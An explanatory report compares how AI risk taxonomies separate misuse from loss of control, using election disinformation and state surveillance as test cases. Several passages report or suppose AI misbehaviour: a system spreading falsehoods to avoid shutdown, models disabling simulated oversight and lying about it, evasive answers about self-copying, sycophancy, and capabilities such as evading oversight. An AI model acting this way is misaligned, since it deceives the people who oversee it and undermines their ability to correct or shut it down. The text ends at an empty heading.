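# Misuse and loss of control in AI risk taxonomies: where the line is drawn

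## Misuse, loss of control and what makes a good classification

Researchers, governments and AI companies keep lists, called risk taxonomies, of the ways AI could cause harm. Companies test new models for the dangers on their lists, and legislatures turn some entries into legal duties. Many taxonomies separate *misuse*, harm that people do with AI, from *loss of control*, harm that follows when people can no longer direct the AI. Surveillance, political persuasion and deception are hard to place in either category because a government, a campaign or an AI system itself may carry them out.

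Suppose an AI system floods voters with false messages in the weeks before an election. The tools for this are already in everyday use. Javaid reported in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that American campaigns taught bots to sound like their candidates and text with voters. The Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth over $137 million before the November 2026 midterms, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Many of those advertisements may have been accurate.

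Suppose a party ordered the flood. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen at scale, using groups of cooperating AI agents that imitate how people behave in online communities. The agents would be carrying out the party's instructions.

Suppose a firm trains a system to win attention or votes, and nobody asks it for falsehoods. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a small version of this case. Two small open-weight language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote campaign messages for real candidates, a simulated audience of twenty personas picked the messages it preferred, and the models were trained on the winning messages. Although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, the share of election messages containing disinformation rose from 5.7% to about 7% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama.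 In a parallel test with social media posts, one training method raised the share from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but lowered it from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. Because the voters were simulated and another model did the grading, the experiment is decent evidence that training for popularity can increase falsehoods, but it gives a poor estimate of how much.

In another version, which is hypothetical, the system pursues an aim of its own. For example, its training might have left it with a tendency to keep itself running, so it sends false messages about the candidates who have promised to switch it off.

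A voter who reads the messages cannot tell which of these stories is true, and the damage to the election may be identical. All three fit under one entry, election interference, in a list sorted by what AI harms, but they need separate entries in a list sorted by cause. Whether the difference matters depends on the list's purpose, and it matters a good deal to most users (developers, regulators, courts).

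### The basic terms

Misuse, which some sources call malicious use, is harm that a person or organisation intentionally causes using an AI system. Sources differ on how strictly they require intent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, wrote more loosely of people who use AI "in an unethical manner", with malice as the clearest case. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, require that people deploy the system deliberately to cause harm. Arguably, the conduct of the firm that trained for engagement counts as misuse under the looser wording but not under the stricter one.

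Misalignment is a tendency of an AI system to act against the intentions of its developer or user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, adds "specific communities, or society as a whole" to the people whose intentions may count. But if society's intentions count, a propaganda bot that perfectly obeys its political party is also misaligned, so the definition no longer separates misalignment from misuse.

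Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Researchers disagree about how bad and how lasting this must be to count. The international report reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording because it keeps the focus on catastrophes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that even a chatbot getting round a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) adds that people can lose control of things they care about without any AI gaining it.

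Misalignment is one possible cause of loss of control. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) treats risks from misaligned systems that seek power as one class of loss-of-control risks. Another possible cause is a person who instructs a system to undermine human control, whether out of malice or, the international report suggests, because they believe people should have less control over AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also notes that loss of control may arise with or without intent. Misuse and loss of control can therefore occur together, as when a terrorist releases a self-copying AI system that nobody can stop.

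Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises from interactions among many actors and systems, without any one of them intending it. If every campaign in a country starts using AI to write messages because its rivals have, and voters stop believing anything they read, it is hard to say who is responsible.

Catastrophic risk differs from all of these because only the size of the harm defines it. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, or some 800 million people. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses a threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Under Chin's wording, a flood of false messages could be catastrophic without killing anyone if it helped bring that order down.

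### Two meanings of deception

"Deception" is also a confusing term, because writers on AI use it for two different things. One is deceiving the public with fake news reports, cloned voices or invented quotations. The other is an AI system deceiving the people who oversee it, for instance by hiding what it has done or deliberately scoring badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The international report covers both meanings by defining deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system's own objectives and actions.

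A system can deceive the public without deceiving its overseers, and the reverse is also possible. The party's propaganda bot deceives millions of voters but may be entirely transparent to the party official who runs it. The international report describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about having done so. No member of the public was involved. Lists tend to file deception of the public under misuse because someone usually directs it, and they file deception of overseers under loss of control because it is a way for a system to escape their control. A list that has only the word "deception" leaves the reader to guess which kind is meant. In the third version of the election story, the system both misleads voters and keeps its developer from noticing.

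### Exclusive, exhaustive and one axis at a time

A dependable set of categories is both *exclusive*, meaning that no case falls into two categories, and *exhaustive*, meaning that every case falls into at least one. If a hospital sorted its patients into children, fractures and emergencies, the groups would be neither exclusive nor exhaustive. A child who arrived by ambulance with a broken leg would belong in all three, and an adult with mild asthma would belong in none.

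Each of the three words is fine on its own, but the hospital has made one list from the answers to three different questions: how old the patient is, what the complaint is, and how urgent it is. Each such question is called an *axis*. If the hospital sorts by age alone, the overlap disappears, because every patient is either a child or an adult.

Lists of AI risks often mix different kinds of category. "Surveillance" is an activity, "loss of control" is a relation between people and a system, and "catastrophic" describes the size of a harm. "Misuse" depends on someone's intent, while "manipulation" often refers to what a model can do. "Political security", the heading that a 2018 report on malicious use gave to surveillance, persuasion and deception, refers to what is harmed. The same event can therefore fall under several headings. If a government uses AI to watch its whole population, that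 is surveillance, misuse and, if the population is large enough, a catastrophe, so adding up the entries would count one danger three times.

It helps to classify risks on separate axes. Grey and Segerie use two, cause and severity, so a misuse case can be local or catastrophic without changing its category. Chin describes every risk on seven axes, including intent, the entity that acts (people, AI or a combination), and what Chin calls competency, which is whether a model succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted.

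Classifying a risk by its cause can still give more than one right answer, because an event can have several causes. Grey and Segerie's causal axis has three values, misuse, misalignment and systemic risk (their name for what this report calls structural risk), and they acknowledge that these overlap. They list large-scale disinformation campaigns under misuse and the flooding of information systems with AI-generated content under systemic risk. Both could easily occur in the same election, with the campaigns producing much of the AI-generated content.

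### From accidents to loss of control

The division between misuse and loss of control is more recent than it seems. In 2019, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the prevailing approach was to divide AI risks into misuse and *accidents*, meaning harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. They objected that both categories cover only the last step in the chain of causes, which is either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong.

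Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better vision software would not have changed those decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also cite Europe's railways in 1914, which worked as designed and which nobody misused. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, their interlocking timetables forced governments into all-or-nothing mobilisation.

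They proposed a structural *perspective* to complement the misuse and accident perspectives. Later writers often list structural risk as a third category, which can lead to double counting because the Uber crash, for example, was both an accident and a product of structure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that structural risk would have vague boundaries as a category.

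The other pair of terms gained official standing at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named two areas of focus. Misuse risks were cases where new AI capabilities help a bad actor, for example in biological attacks or cyberattacks. Loss of control risks were those that advanced AI could pose if it failed to share the values and intentions people want it to have. Loss of control is much narrower than the 2019 category of "accident" that it replaced, so the Uber crash fits neither misuse nor loss of control.

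False messages to voters had no settled place. The introduction left misinformation, along with bias and mass automation, to other international and domestic processes. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, published days before the summit, put deliberate disinformation under misuse, unintended damage to the information environment under societal harms, and the ability of AI systems to manipulate people under loss of control. At the summit, the misuse roundtable covered biosecurity and cybersecurity, while a separate roundtable on the integration of AI into society covered election disruption, according to the chairs' summary, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023*. The discussion paper also brought structural risk back under loss of control, since one of its two routes to loss of control is that people hand over more and more decisions to AI under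 economic and competitive pressure.

Dividing AI risks into misuse and loss of control was a reasonable way to set the agenda for a two-day meeting of about 100 participants, and the division has remained in use since. The South Korean internet company NAVER sorts the harms of AI into "loss of control" and "misuse", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks its framework down partly for leaving out manipulation.

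### What depends on the line

The choice between misuse and loss of control most obviously affects who is blamed. If a party ordered the flood, there is an official to prosecute. If engagement training produced it, responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firm that built the application, whoever deployed it and the users, and the international report warns that such harms are hard to trace to any particular design choice. Negligence is hard to place in any scheme based on intent. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, so calling something an accident does not by itself excuse anyone.

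The choice of safeguard also depends on which side of the line a harm falls. Chin lists identity checks on customers, detection of malicious users and stronger security around the model for intentional harm, and accountability mechanisms and analysis of why a system failed for unintentional harm. One set can't replace the other. Closing the party's account stops the flood it ordered, at least until the party opens another account. The engagement-trained system has no malicious user to ban, and El and Zou's results suggest that telling it to be truthful is not enough, so somebody has to change its training.

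Different people also work on each kind of risk. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly observed that those who worry about misuse consult people from biotechnology and other fields whose products can be used for good or harm, while those who worry about accidents turn to machine learning engineers, and that a structural view calls for social scientists and historians. Among governments, the scope of the 2023 summit assigned misinformation to a different set of institutions.

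Public AI benchmarks contain few or no questions about some of these risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the 194,955 questions in six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found 642 questions, about a third of one percent, on manipulating, persuading or deceiving people. None concerned evading human oversight or AI systems colluding with one another. A language model did the sorting, in substantial agreement with human experts. The count leaves out companies' own tests, some of which do look for concealment from overseers. But even thorough tests for misuse and loss of control could miss the engagement-trained system. Misuse tests check whether a model will help someone who asks for propaganda, but nobody asks this system for any. It also need not hide anything from its overseers or resist correction,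 which are the behaviors that loss-of-control tests look for.

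## Political security as a kind of misuse: the 2018 report and state surveillance

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is an early and influential account of political misuse, such as a party ordering a flood of false messages. Twenty-six researchers published it in February 2018, after a 2017 workshop in Oxford. The report examines how people might use AI to attack one another, and divides the threats into digital, physical and political security. It covers only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years.

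In the 2018 report, digital security means the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, so an attacker threatens it by reading, altering or blocking data. Physical security concerns physical attacks on people or infrastructure, for example with drones. Political security is a society's ability to hold "truthful, free, and productive discussions about matters of public importance" and to carry out broadly just policies by legitimate means.

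### Surveillance, persuasion and deception

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to threaten political security by automating surveillance, persuasion and deception. They argued that AI would aid surveillance mainly by lowering its cost. Existing systems could gather data on most citizens, but many authoritarian regimes could not afford to make good use of it. AI can help officials decide whom to watch by analysing social networks to identify the current or future leaders of subversive groups, and it can find the few video clips worth an official's time. Once trained, a face recognition system can run on many camera feeds for much less than the wages of the people who would otherwise watch them.

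Persuasion similarly takes less work with AI. A campaign could infer something about people's personalities from their public social media profiles, then choose what to tell each voter in a swing district and when. It could also map who influences whom, then approach the most influential people with offers or feed them disinformation.

The 2018 report's examples of deception include forged videos of leaders making inflammatory remarks and bots that pose as citizens with political views. Forgery also helps people caught on genuine video, since they can now call it a fake. The report described the effect of political bots on opinion as unclear, although there was evidence that bots did a good deal to spread fake news.

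One of the 2018 report's examples shows how loosely these activities are related. In a "denial-of-information" attack, bots post so much false or merely distracting material that real news becomes hard to find. An attacker could do this using only accurate posts about football. The posts would not deceive anyone or change anyone's mind about a candidate, but they would make it harder for voters to learn what the government had done.

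### What the authors left out

The report covers only cases where somebody, acting alone or for an organisation, "deploys AI technology or compromises an AI system" to undermine the security of another person, organisation or group. Because compromising a system is enough, the attacker need not own any AI. Someone who alters a stop sign so that a passing self-driving car misreads it and crashes would be covered, even though the car's owner and maker have done nothing hostile.

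In the election story, the rule covers the party that orders the flood. It does not cover the firm that trains a system to win attention, because the firm wants clicks and is not trying to harm anyone's security. It also does not cover the system that pursues an aim of its own, since no person or organisation had that aim. Brundage and colleagues left that last kind of problem to the field of AI safety, which they described as concerned with unintended harm.

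The 2018 report also excludes algorithmic bias, which it calls an "unintentional" form of misuse. It therefore treats malicious use as only one part of misuse, whereas some later writers treat the two terms as synonyms. The report also leaves out indirect effects, such as threats to security that might follow from mass unemployment, and dangers that come from the interaction of actors who mean no harm. It gives two examples of such dangers, rival developers who neglect safety to get ahead and a conflict that escalates out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster. The second might well be classed as loss of control today.

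The report left these threats out deliberately, calling them "real, important, and urgent". A note in its chapter on political security repeats the warning and mentions the concentration of data, corporate or state control of the technology, and unequal access to its benefits. A year later, Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the report, also co-wrote an argument that the categories of misuse and accident miss structural causes. When a later list borrows the heading "political security" but drops the scope rule, readers may assume that whenever AI damages politics, somebody meant it to.

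*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* does not keep entirely to its own rule that misuse requires an intent to undermine security. It describes the political effect of information technology in liberal democracies as more of an "emergent phenomenon", produced by a web of companies, agencies and other actors, while states like China make a deliberate effort to shape political discussion. Only the deliberate effort meets the test of intent. The report also discusses Facebook's experiment on the news feeds of over half a million users, which slightly changed the emotional tone of what those users posted, and Google's plan to rank the Russian outlets Russia Today and Sputnik lower, although neither company was obviously trying to undermine anyone's security. It would have been hard to cover political security without discussing the power of platforms, which suggests that the subject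 includes more than intentional harm.

### Where the three domains overlap

Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that their domains are "not mutually exclusive". The hacking of the Clinton campaign in 2016 was an attack on computer systems that also disrupted an election. Robots that let a well-equipped group force an unwilling population to comply would threaten both physical and political security. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb enters a ministry in Berlin, recognises the finance minister and kills her. Brundage and colleagues put this scenario under physical security, although the assassination of a minister is also a political event.

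An attack may also do political damage indirectly. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that hacking and terrorism could give political institutions a justification for more authoritarian policies. In that case, the harm to political security comes from the government's response to the attack.

The domains overlap because they classify attacks in two different ways. "Digital" and "physical" largely describe where an attack takes place, while "political" describes what it damages. A table with separate columns for the means of attack and the thing harmed would list the Clinton hack once, as digital and political. The overlap caused few problems in the report, which was a survey of threats and defences in which readers could skip chapters. It would matter to an agency that counted attacks by domain or assigned each domain to a different office.

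### When the state is the one watching

Surveillance is harder to classify as malicious than propaganda is. Most governments would describe their surveillance as a public service, and many officials would be sincere, but few governments would say the same of their propaganda about a rival. Brundage and colleagues were concerned with the intentional use of AI to bring about harmful outcomes, and they specified in a parenthesis that this meant harmful "from the victim's point of view", so a secret police force's work isn't exempt because the force calls it public safety.

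Judged only from the victim's point of view, however, too many uses of AI count as malicious. Police who use face recognition to find a bomber aim to undermine the security of the bomber and the group behind the bombing, so the scope rule, read literally, makes this a malicious use. That is clearly not the intended reading, because the report elsewhere lists criminal investigation and counterterrorism among the defences that AI makes possible, with face recognition and social network analysis as examples. In the chapter on political security, network analysis also helps an authoritarian regime find the leaders of a subversive group. The two uses differ in whether the regime and its purposes are legitimate, which cannot be determined from the victim's point of view or from the technique.

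*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* says that surveillance tools can "catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens" and that legitimate and illegitimate use may differ in degree or in safeguards. It says the public ought to debate the difference, but does not propose a threshold.

In another of the report's scenarios, an office worker named Avinash is angry about cyberattacks and corruption. He posts long rants online, orders materials for a protest sign and buys some smoke bombs to set off at the end of a speech in a park. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace and tells him that a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a potential threat. When he objects, the officer replies that nobody can argue with 99.9% accuracy.

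If the figure means that the system wrongly flags one harmless person in a thousand, it would flag about 50,000 harmless people in a country of 50 million. If Avinash is one of them, his arrest is a mistake, and a list that separates misuse from accidents would count it as an accident. But if the government built the system to discourage protest, the system worked as intended when it caught him, and the arrest would count as misuse. The officer who arrests him may honestly believe that the system is meant to find threats, even if a minister intends it to discourage protest.

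### The European Union bans practices and exempts national security

European legislators avoided most of this by regulating conduct instead of malice. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain practices. These practices make up the Act's "unacceptable" risk level, above high, limited and minimal risk (DLA Piper, 2024).

Several of the bans concern surveillance. They prohibit building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV. They also prohibit using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Social scoring is illegal where it leads to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the original behaviour. Police may use live face recognition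 in public places only to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They need a basis in national law and permission from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they may start first and request permission within 24 hours.

Under these rules, a prosecutor or regulator does not have to show that the watcher wished anyone harm. The Act's ban on manipulation goes further, since it covers deceptive techniques that have the objective *or the effect* of seriously distorting people's behaviour, if significant harm is likely. It could arguably cover the engagement-trained system in the election story, which the 2018 scope rule excludes.

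However, Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public bodies or private contractors. It does so because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. If an agency later uses an excluded system for ordinary policing, the Act applies.

Whether Avinash's arrest was legal would depend on which office ran the software. Article 5 forbids police to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime, but it permits software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The smoke bombs might count as such facts and the rants probably would not, so a court could rule either way. If a domestic intelligence service ran the same software only for national security, Article 5 would not apply. Avinash might still have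 a claim under his country's constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights.

The exclusion reflects how powers are divided between the EU and its member states, not which surveillance is more dangerous. A list of AI risks compiled from Article 5 would therefore include live face recognition by the police but omit its use by intelligence services.

### China sorts risks by where they arise

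China's AI Safety Governance Framework classifies risks differently. Its publisher, TC260, is the national cybersecurity standards committee and works under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, has three classes of risk, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Inherent risks lie in the technology itself, such as flaws in an algorithm or its data. Application risks arise when people use the technology. Derivative risks are the wider effects of large-scale adoption on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which replaced version 2.0 this September, keeps the same classes and adds an appendix on the risks of AI agents.

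Neither misuse nor loss of control is a class in this scheme, and the terms do not always mean what a Western reader expects. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, quote version 2.0's warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The warning is about extremists and terrorists getting this knowledge from AI systems, so Sheehan and Singer sensibly discuss the passage as misuse. Version 2.0 also uses the phrase in the more familiar sense. It calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations.

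The first version, from 2024, was even further from the usual division. Chin notes that it split application risks into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. According to DLA Piper, the cognitive risks included "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their existing views, and "cognitive warfare", which broadly means trying to shape what a population thinks as a form of conflict. The ethical risks included the possibility of AI becoming uncontrollable, along with discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order.

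The Chinese scheme thus covers persuasion and deception, but its idea of what they threaten is somewhat different from what Brundage and colleagues wanted to protect. In Chinese official doctrine, political security means above all the security of the regime and its institutions. A researcher quoted in China Daily said the higher aim of version 2.0 was to protect national security, keep society stable and ensure that humanity survives. Sheehan and Singer observe that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, and that officials who worry about AI escaping human control are also worried about it escaping the party's control.

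The same AI system can be a threat to political security or a safeguard for it, depending on whether the term refers to open debate or to the stability of the regime. Suppose a system finds posts that criticise the government and reports the people who wrote them to the police. The 2018 report would class this as a clear threat to political security, since it uses the suppression of debate as an example. An official whose first concern is the stability of the regime would see the system as part of the defence against a threat posed by the posts. The three Chinese classes do not help an outsider choose between these readings, because they sort risks by origin and not by who is watching whom.

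The framework is not binding, but it feeds into rules that are. Sheehan and Singer report that standards for labelling AI-generated content, part of the plan to carry out the first version, took effect within about a year. They think the framework's main audience is domestic, which makes it better evidence of what Chinese policymakers believe than a diplomatic text would be. Still, not every entry should be read as a statement of government priorities.

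### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, the limits of acceptable surveillance became the subject of a contract dispute between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms with the department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, the department asked AI companies for unrestricted access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*.

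The department's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon* that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance and wanted to use the model "for all lawful purposes". He said it would not let any company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions. Anthropic had until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to agree.

Anthropic replied that military decisions belong to the government and that it had never objected to a particular operation. But it said AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values" in a narrow set of cases, including mass domestic surveillance. It supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

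Neither side changed its position. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Hegseth announced on the Friday that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. His order, quoted by Built In, barred any contractor, supplier or partner of the US military from commercial activity with the company. President Trump told all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, according to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic later sued over the designation. In a further statement, it responded to the accusation that it wanted a say in operations by arguing that its exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", not operational decisions.

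The case bears on classification because both parties disavowed mass domestic surveillance but disagreed about who should define it and whether the law was a sufficient limit. The 2018 report's argument about cost applies here. American agencies have bought commercial records, including phone location histories, that they might have needed a warrant to demand from a phone company. The practical danger was limited while few analysts were available to read these records. A capable model could combine them into an account of where millions of people go and whom they meet, and each step might be legal. A contract allowing "all lawful purposes" would permit this unless a court or Congress objected, whereas a contract that forbids mass surveillance might not.

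The department still has a reasonable point. Nobody elected Anthropic, its terms bind only the customers who accept them, and a government that dislikes them can buy from another supplier. A private contract is therefore a weak way to provide a constitutional safeguard. But this is mainly an argument for better law, and it does not show that everything current law allows is harmless.

Anthropic's line also differs from the one Brundage and colleagues drew in their 2018 report, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one of its co-founders, Jack Clark, co-wrote it. Anthropic objected to the surveillance of Americans by their own government but accepted lawful intelligence work abroad. This distinction makes sense if the worry is about democracy, since a government that watches its own voters can use what it learns to stay in power. It is harder to defend if the worry is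 about privacy, because it makes little difference to the people being watched whether the government collecting data on their movements is their own.

### Whose intent, whose law, whose security

If misuse is defined by intent and includes state surveillance, ill will is a poor test of that intent, because outsiders can rarely prove it and the officials who run a system may not have any. A more workable test is whether the officials intended the surveillance itself. A police force that records the face of everyone at a demonstration does so deliberately, even if it only wants the day to stay peaceful. By this test, the monitoring that caught Avinash was deliberate whatever the minister's motives, and the wrongful flags among the 50,000 were errors within it. "Malicious" is then the wrong word for the category. The test also covers police who are looking for the bomber, so intent can't be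 the only condition for misuse.

If illegality were a second condition for misuse, a legislature could remove an item from the list of AI risks by legalizing it, and the governments with the fewest limits on their power would appear to commit the least misuse. Company terms have a similar weakness, because the same conduct can be misuse with one supplier's model and not with another's. International human rights law offers a partial solution. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, and the UN committee that interprets it has held that interference can be arbitrary even when domestic law allows it. But the committee cannot force a state to comply, and China has signed the covenant without ratifying it. It seems better for a taxonomy to record whether a use was lawful, and under which law, separately from whether it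 was harmful.

The system that reports critics to the police makes the government safer and the critics less safe, so an entry that lists only "security" as what is at stake could refer to either side's. One of the schemes that Chin surveys has separate entries for weaponisation by criminals and by states, which at least avoids the assumption that the attacker is always an outlaw. If an entry also names the people under surveillance as those harmed, readers in China, the EU and the US could agree on what happened even if they disagreed about whether to call it misuse.

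## The International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes unintended harm, which Brundage and colleagues left out. It is the second full edition of an assessment that governments initiated at the Bletchley Park summit. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations.

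The assessment has divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks since its first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), kept these categories the following January.

Malicious use is another name for misuse. A malfunction is a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. Systemic risks arise when AI changes how people behave, how organisations work or how society is structured, so they largely coincide with structural risks. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for something else, as both editions point out.) The contents of the categories have changed more than the categories themselves:

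| Category | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
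| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues state that the categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", but use them because they provide a structured way to analyse different mechanisms of harm. That is a fair defence for a review of the evidence, which has to organise its chapters somehow.

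The categories overlap because malicious use depends on what a person wanted, malfunction on whether the system did what its developer or user wanted, and systemic risk on how widely people use AI. An election would fall into all three if a political party ordered a flood of false messages, its model also invented a scandal the party never asked for, and every rival party used AI the same way until voters stopped believing anything.

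### Influence and manipulation

The 2025 edition's section on manipulating public opinion focused on people who want to affect political outcomes. The next edition's section covers "influence and manipulation" in general, and Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. This definition includes manipulation by scammers and by chatbots whose developers intend no harm.

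The section therefore includes much that is not malicious. Bengio and colleagues write that some of the harms, "such as dependence on AI, occur unintentionally". They describe how companion apps that developers have tuned for engagement can foster psychological dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs. They also discuss sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter or agree with users even when that means giving them false information. The section reflects a shift in research during the year from misleading content broadcast at scale to these subtler effects. The firm in the election story that trains a system to win attention would fit here, under malicious use, although it has no malicious aim.

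Dependence and sycophancy appear again under systemic risks, in the section on human autonomy, as does some of the evidence. In one experiment, 1,506 people wrote about social media with an AI system that gave slanted suggestions. Their opinions moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% noticed the slant. Bengio and colleagues list this experiment among their estimates of how well models can manipulate people, then cite it in the autonomy section as an example of people relying too heavily on automated advice. Both readings are reasonable, and in real life the choice between them would depend on who had slanted the suggestions and why.

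In another experiment, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems got better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without becoming more accurate. Bengio and colleagues cite this under malicious use as evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to manipulate, and again under loss of control to show how a system becomes misaligned.

The section's examples of persuasive content are just as mixed. In one, GPT-4 argues a person out of a conspiracy theory about the attacks of 11 September 2001, which is arguably a benefit. Another is a phishing email. In the third, Claude Opus 3, which researchers had told to defend its goal at all costs, gives evasive answers when a simulated manager asks whether it has copied itself to another server. The report classifies this last example under malicious use, even though it shows an AI deceiving its overseers.

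### Persuasion and deception as capabilities

The section on loss of control also lists persuasion and deception, in a table of seven capabilities that could help a system escape control. The other five are acting autonomously, inferring what people believe, recognising its own situation (for example, that it is being tested), evading oversight, and copying itself.

This overlap is less of a double count than it looks, because a capability is distinct from the harms it can cause. Persuasive ability could help a fraudster empty a pensioner's bank account, or help a system talk an engineer out of shutting it down. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities purely by a system's outputs and their effects, so the same test of persuasion can inform the assessment of both risks. The corresponding table in the 2025 edition had ten entries, including offensive cyber capabilities, which also had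 their own section under malicious use.

Treating "persuasion" and "loss of control" as alternatives in a single list of dangers can leave gaps in testing. A developer that did this might assign persuasion to its misuse team, which would test whether the model writes good propaganda on request but would have no particular reason to test whether it can win over the staff who supervise it.

### Loss of control on someone's orders

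The 2025 edition introduces malfunctions as "unintended harm", and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to that edition, repeats the phrase in its summary of the category. Yet both editions of the report acknowledge that a system could undermine human control because somebody designed or instructed it to.

In the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that a single motivated person with a sufficiently capable system could tell it to resist interference and ignore all later requests, including that person's own. The motive might be malice or a wish to protect the system's operation from outsiders. Some people also think humanity should give way to superior machines, and Bengio quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who said "we should not resist succession". The 2026 edition adds that people who grow attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions on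 ethical grounds.

A system that obeyed such an instruction would be working as its user intended. It would count as malfunctioning only if the developer had intended something else, so it would not be malfunctioning if the developer gave the order.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: the system has the necessary capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Only the propensity has much to do with malfunction, and it could come from a human instruction instead. The opportunity comes from decisions about access and permissions. A system that can rent cloud computers has chances to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, and companies under competitive pressure may grant such access before they have adequate safeguards. The report classifies loss of control as a malfunction because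 of its technical cause, but it can also have malicious and systemic causes.

The report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, which reflects what researchers have studied. According to Bengio, scenarios in which AI systems undermine control without anyone telling them to have received the most attention, and there has been little work on safeguards against people who cause a loss of control deliberately. There was also limited evidence on how many people would want to do this. Still, someone who wants to free an AI system from human control is easy to overlook if the misuse team is watching for people who want to poison others and the alignment team is watching the model.

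### Tampering with a model's aims

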